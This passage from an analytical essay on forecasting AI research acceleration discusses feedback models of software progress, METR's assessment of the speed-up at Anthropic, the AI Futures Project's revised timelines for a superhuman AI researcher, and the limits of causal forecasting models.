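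With computing power fixed, doubling the labour then raises the speed of research by only 46%. The table shows how many months each doubling of software efficiency takes if the first takes 12.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | after 58 months |
| r = 0.75 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 24 | 30 | none |
| r = 1.5, speed limited to 4 times | 12 | 9.5 | 11 | 17 | 27 | none |
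| r = 1.5, Greenblatt's formula | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 17 | none |

With the speed limit, growth follows the hyperbola exactly for the first two doublings and then falls below it, so almost two years of perfect data would show no sign of the limit. Under Greenblatt's formula, growth never accelerates, because acceleration requires r to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

In reality, the supply of chips is growing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. A growing supply can keep software growing exponentially even when r is below 1. With r = 0.75 and no limit on speed, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at three times that of computing power. The feedback amplifies the growth in chips but can't replace it, so progress slows when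 chip growth slows. Limited electricity may be one cause of such a slowdown. Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre in September 2026 had almost a gigawatt of power for its computers, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Until recently, almost nobody outside the AI companies could check how much AI speeds up their research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, the factor was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it fell to 1.4 when METR included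 models from all developers.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about AI's role.

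If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates by how much. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If software normally provides half to two thirds of the growth in capabilities, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour changes, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or roughly 4 to 9 times given the uncertainty. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report, although the earlier doubts about self-reports still apply.

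Tadepalli questions the assumption that only labour changed. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times the labour if computing power is fixed, but only three times the labour if computing power also triples. Tadepalli calculates that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration. Even if AI caused the extra spending, the distinction matters for the feedback loop, because a loop that needs more chips at every step can't run faster than companies can get them.

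A test by Epoch AI in October 2026 suggests that AI still contributes less to the ideas in AI research than to the rest of the work. Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments for people who choose the direction, but the calculation with r assumes that AI does all the research.

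In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what the assessment implies for each link in the loop when computing power is held constant. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he expected, but he has changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour is useful without extra chips. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, but a limit at several times today's speed remains plausible. He concludes that whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation "could still go either way".

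### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

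Lifland and colleagues got their new model-based dates by keeping the August model and selecting the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. It is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. Selecting runs is legitimate if the model is right and something it considered unlikely has happened. But when a model gives a result less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong, and the few runs that match may then be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland's team looked for the mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on those runs, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

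Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had reached about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Yet they and their colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario. So models improved more slowly than the scenario predicted but were more useful to researchers at a given level of ability. If these errors keep offsetting each other, the scenario's dates could turn out roughly right even though two of its causal links were wrong.

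### A slowdown that was due in 2026

Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* made a causal forecast in the opposite direction, which was that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post attributed much of the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A company could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of the company's computing power. Once the training takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. The post's chart therefore showed a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

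METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November is still tenfold growth a year, so its trend shows no slowdown. The individual records are less clear. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November is a doubling every 7.7 months, very close to the forecast, but the February figure was probably too high by chance. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 gives a doubling every 4.8 months. The forecast for 2026 therefore looks wrong, though not conclusively, and the forecast for 2027 can't be checked yet.

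Reinforcement learning may even have run out of room for growth as predicted, with AI-assisted research making up for the lost progress. The post mentioned this possibility, but much later. Its guess was that AI would double the speed of companies' research when horizons reached about six months, probably in early 2028. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled when the longest horizon of a public model was 27 hours. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, so the guessed horizon was too high by a factor of nearly 40, or somewhat less if Anthropic's unreleased models had longer horizons.

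AI progress has surprised Ryan Greenblatt by being both slower and faster than he expected. He had seen fairly good arguments that more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but the best model at that point managed a little over two hours. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a considerably larger speedup.

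### When the parts are easier to forecast than the total

A causal model can beat a trend line when its parts are separately measurable and behave more regularly than the total. For example, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. A hyperbola would probably fit the total well, but it wouldn't show this shift.

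If one company has 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other has 10% and grows 10-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-fold, 6.6-fold and 8.2-fold. The total's annual growth approaches 10-fold but never exceeds it. A forecaster who looks at the companies separately has no reason to expect a singularity and can focus on whether Anthropic will keep growing 10-fold a year.

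The 10% in the *AI 2027* model, by contrast, determined the shape of the curve, but the only evidence for it was the curve itself and some intuitions about long tasks. With so little support for a parameter, the model replaces the forecaster's guess about the date with a guess about the parameter. This can still be useful, because other people can see the guess and dispute it. Lifland and Jurkovic added a notice in December 2025 that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable with so little evidence. But running thousands of simulations can make the result look better supported than the guess was. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from and no independent validation of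 its most influential models.

Still, the AI Futures Model gave a probability for how much AI would be speeding up research in November 2026, which a line through time horizons couldn't do. Within three months, METR's assessment showed that this part of the model was probably wrong. Correcting it requires better estimates of how much software progress a given amount of research produces and how much a shortage of computing power slows it. METR saw data on algorithmic progress and bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the company redacted these, among other details.
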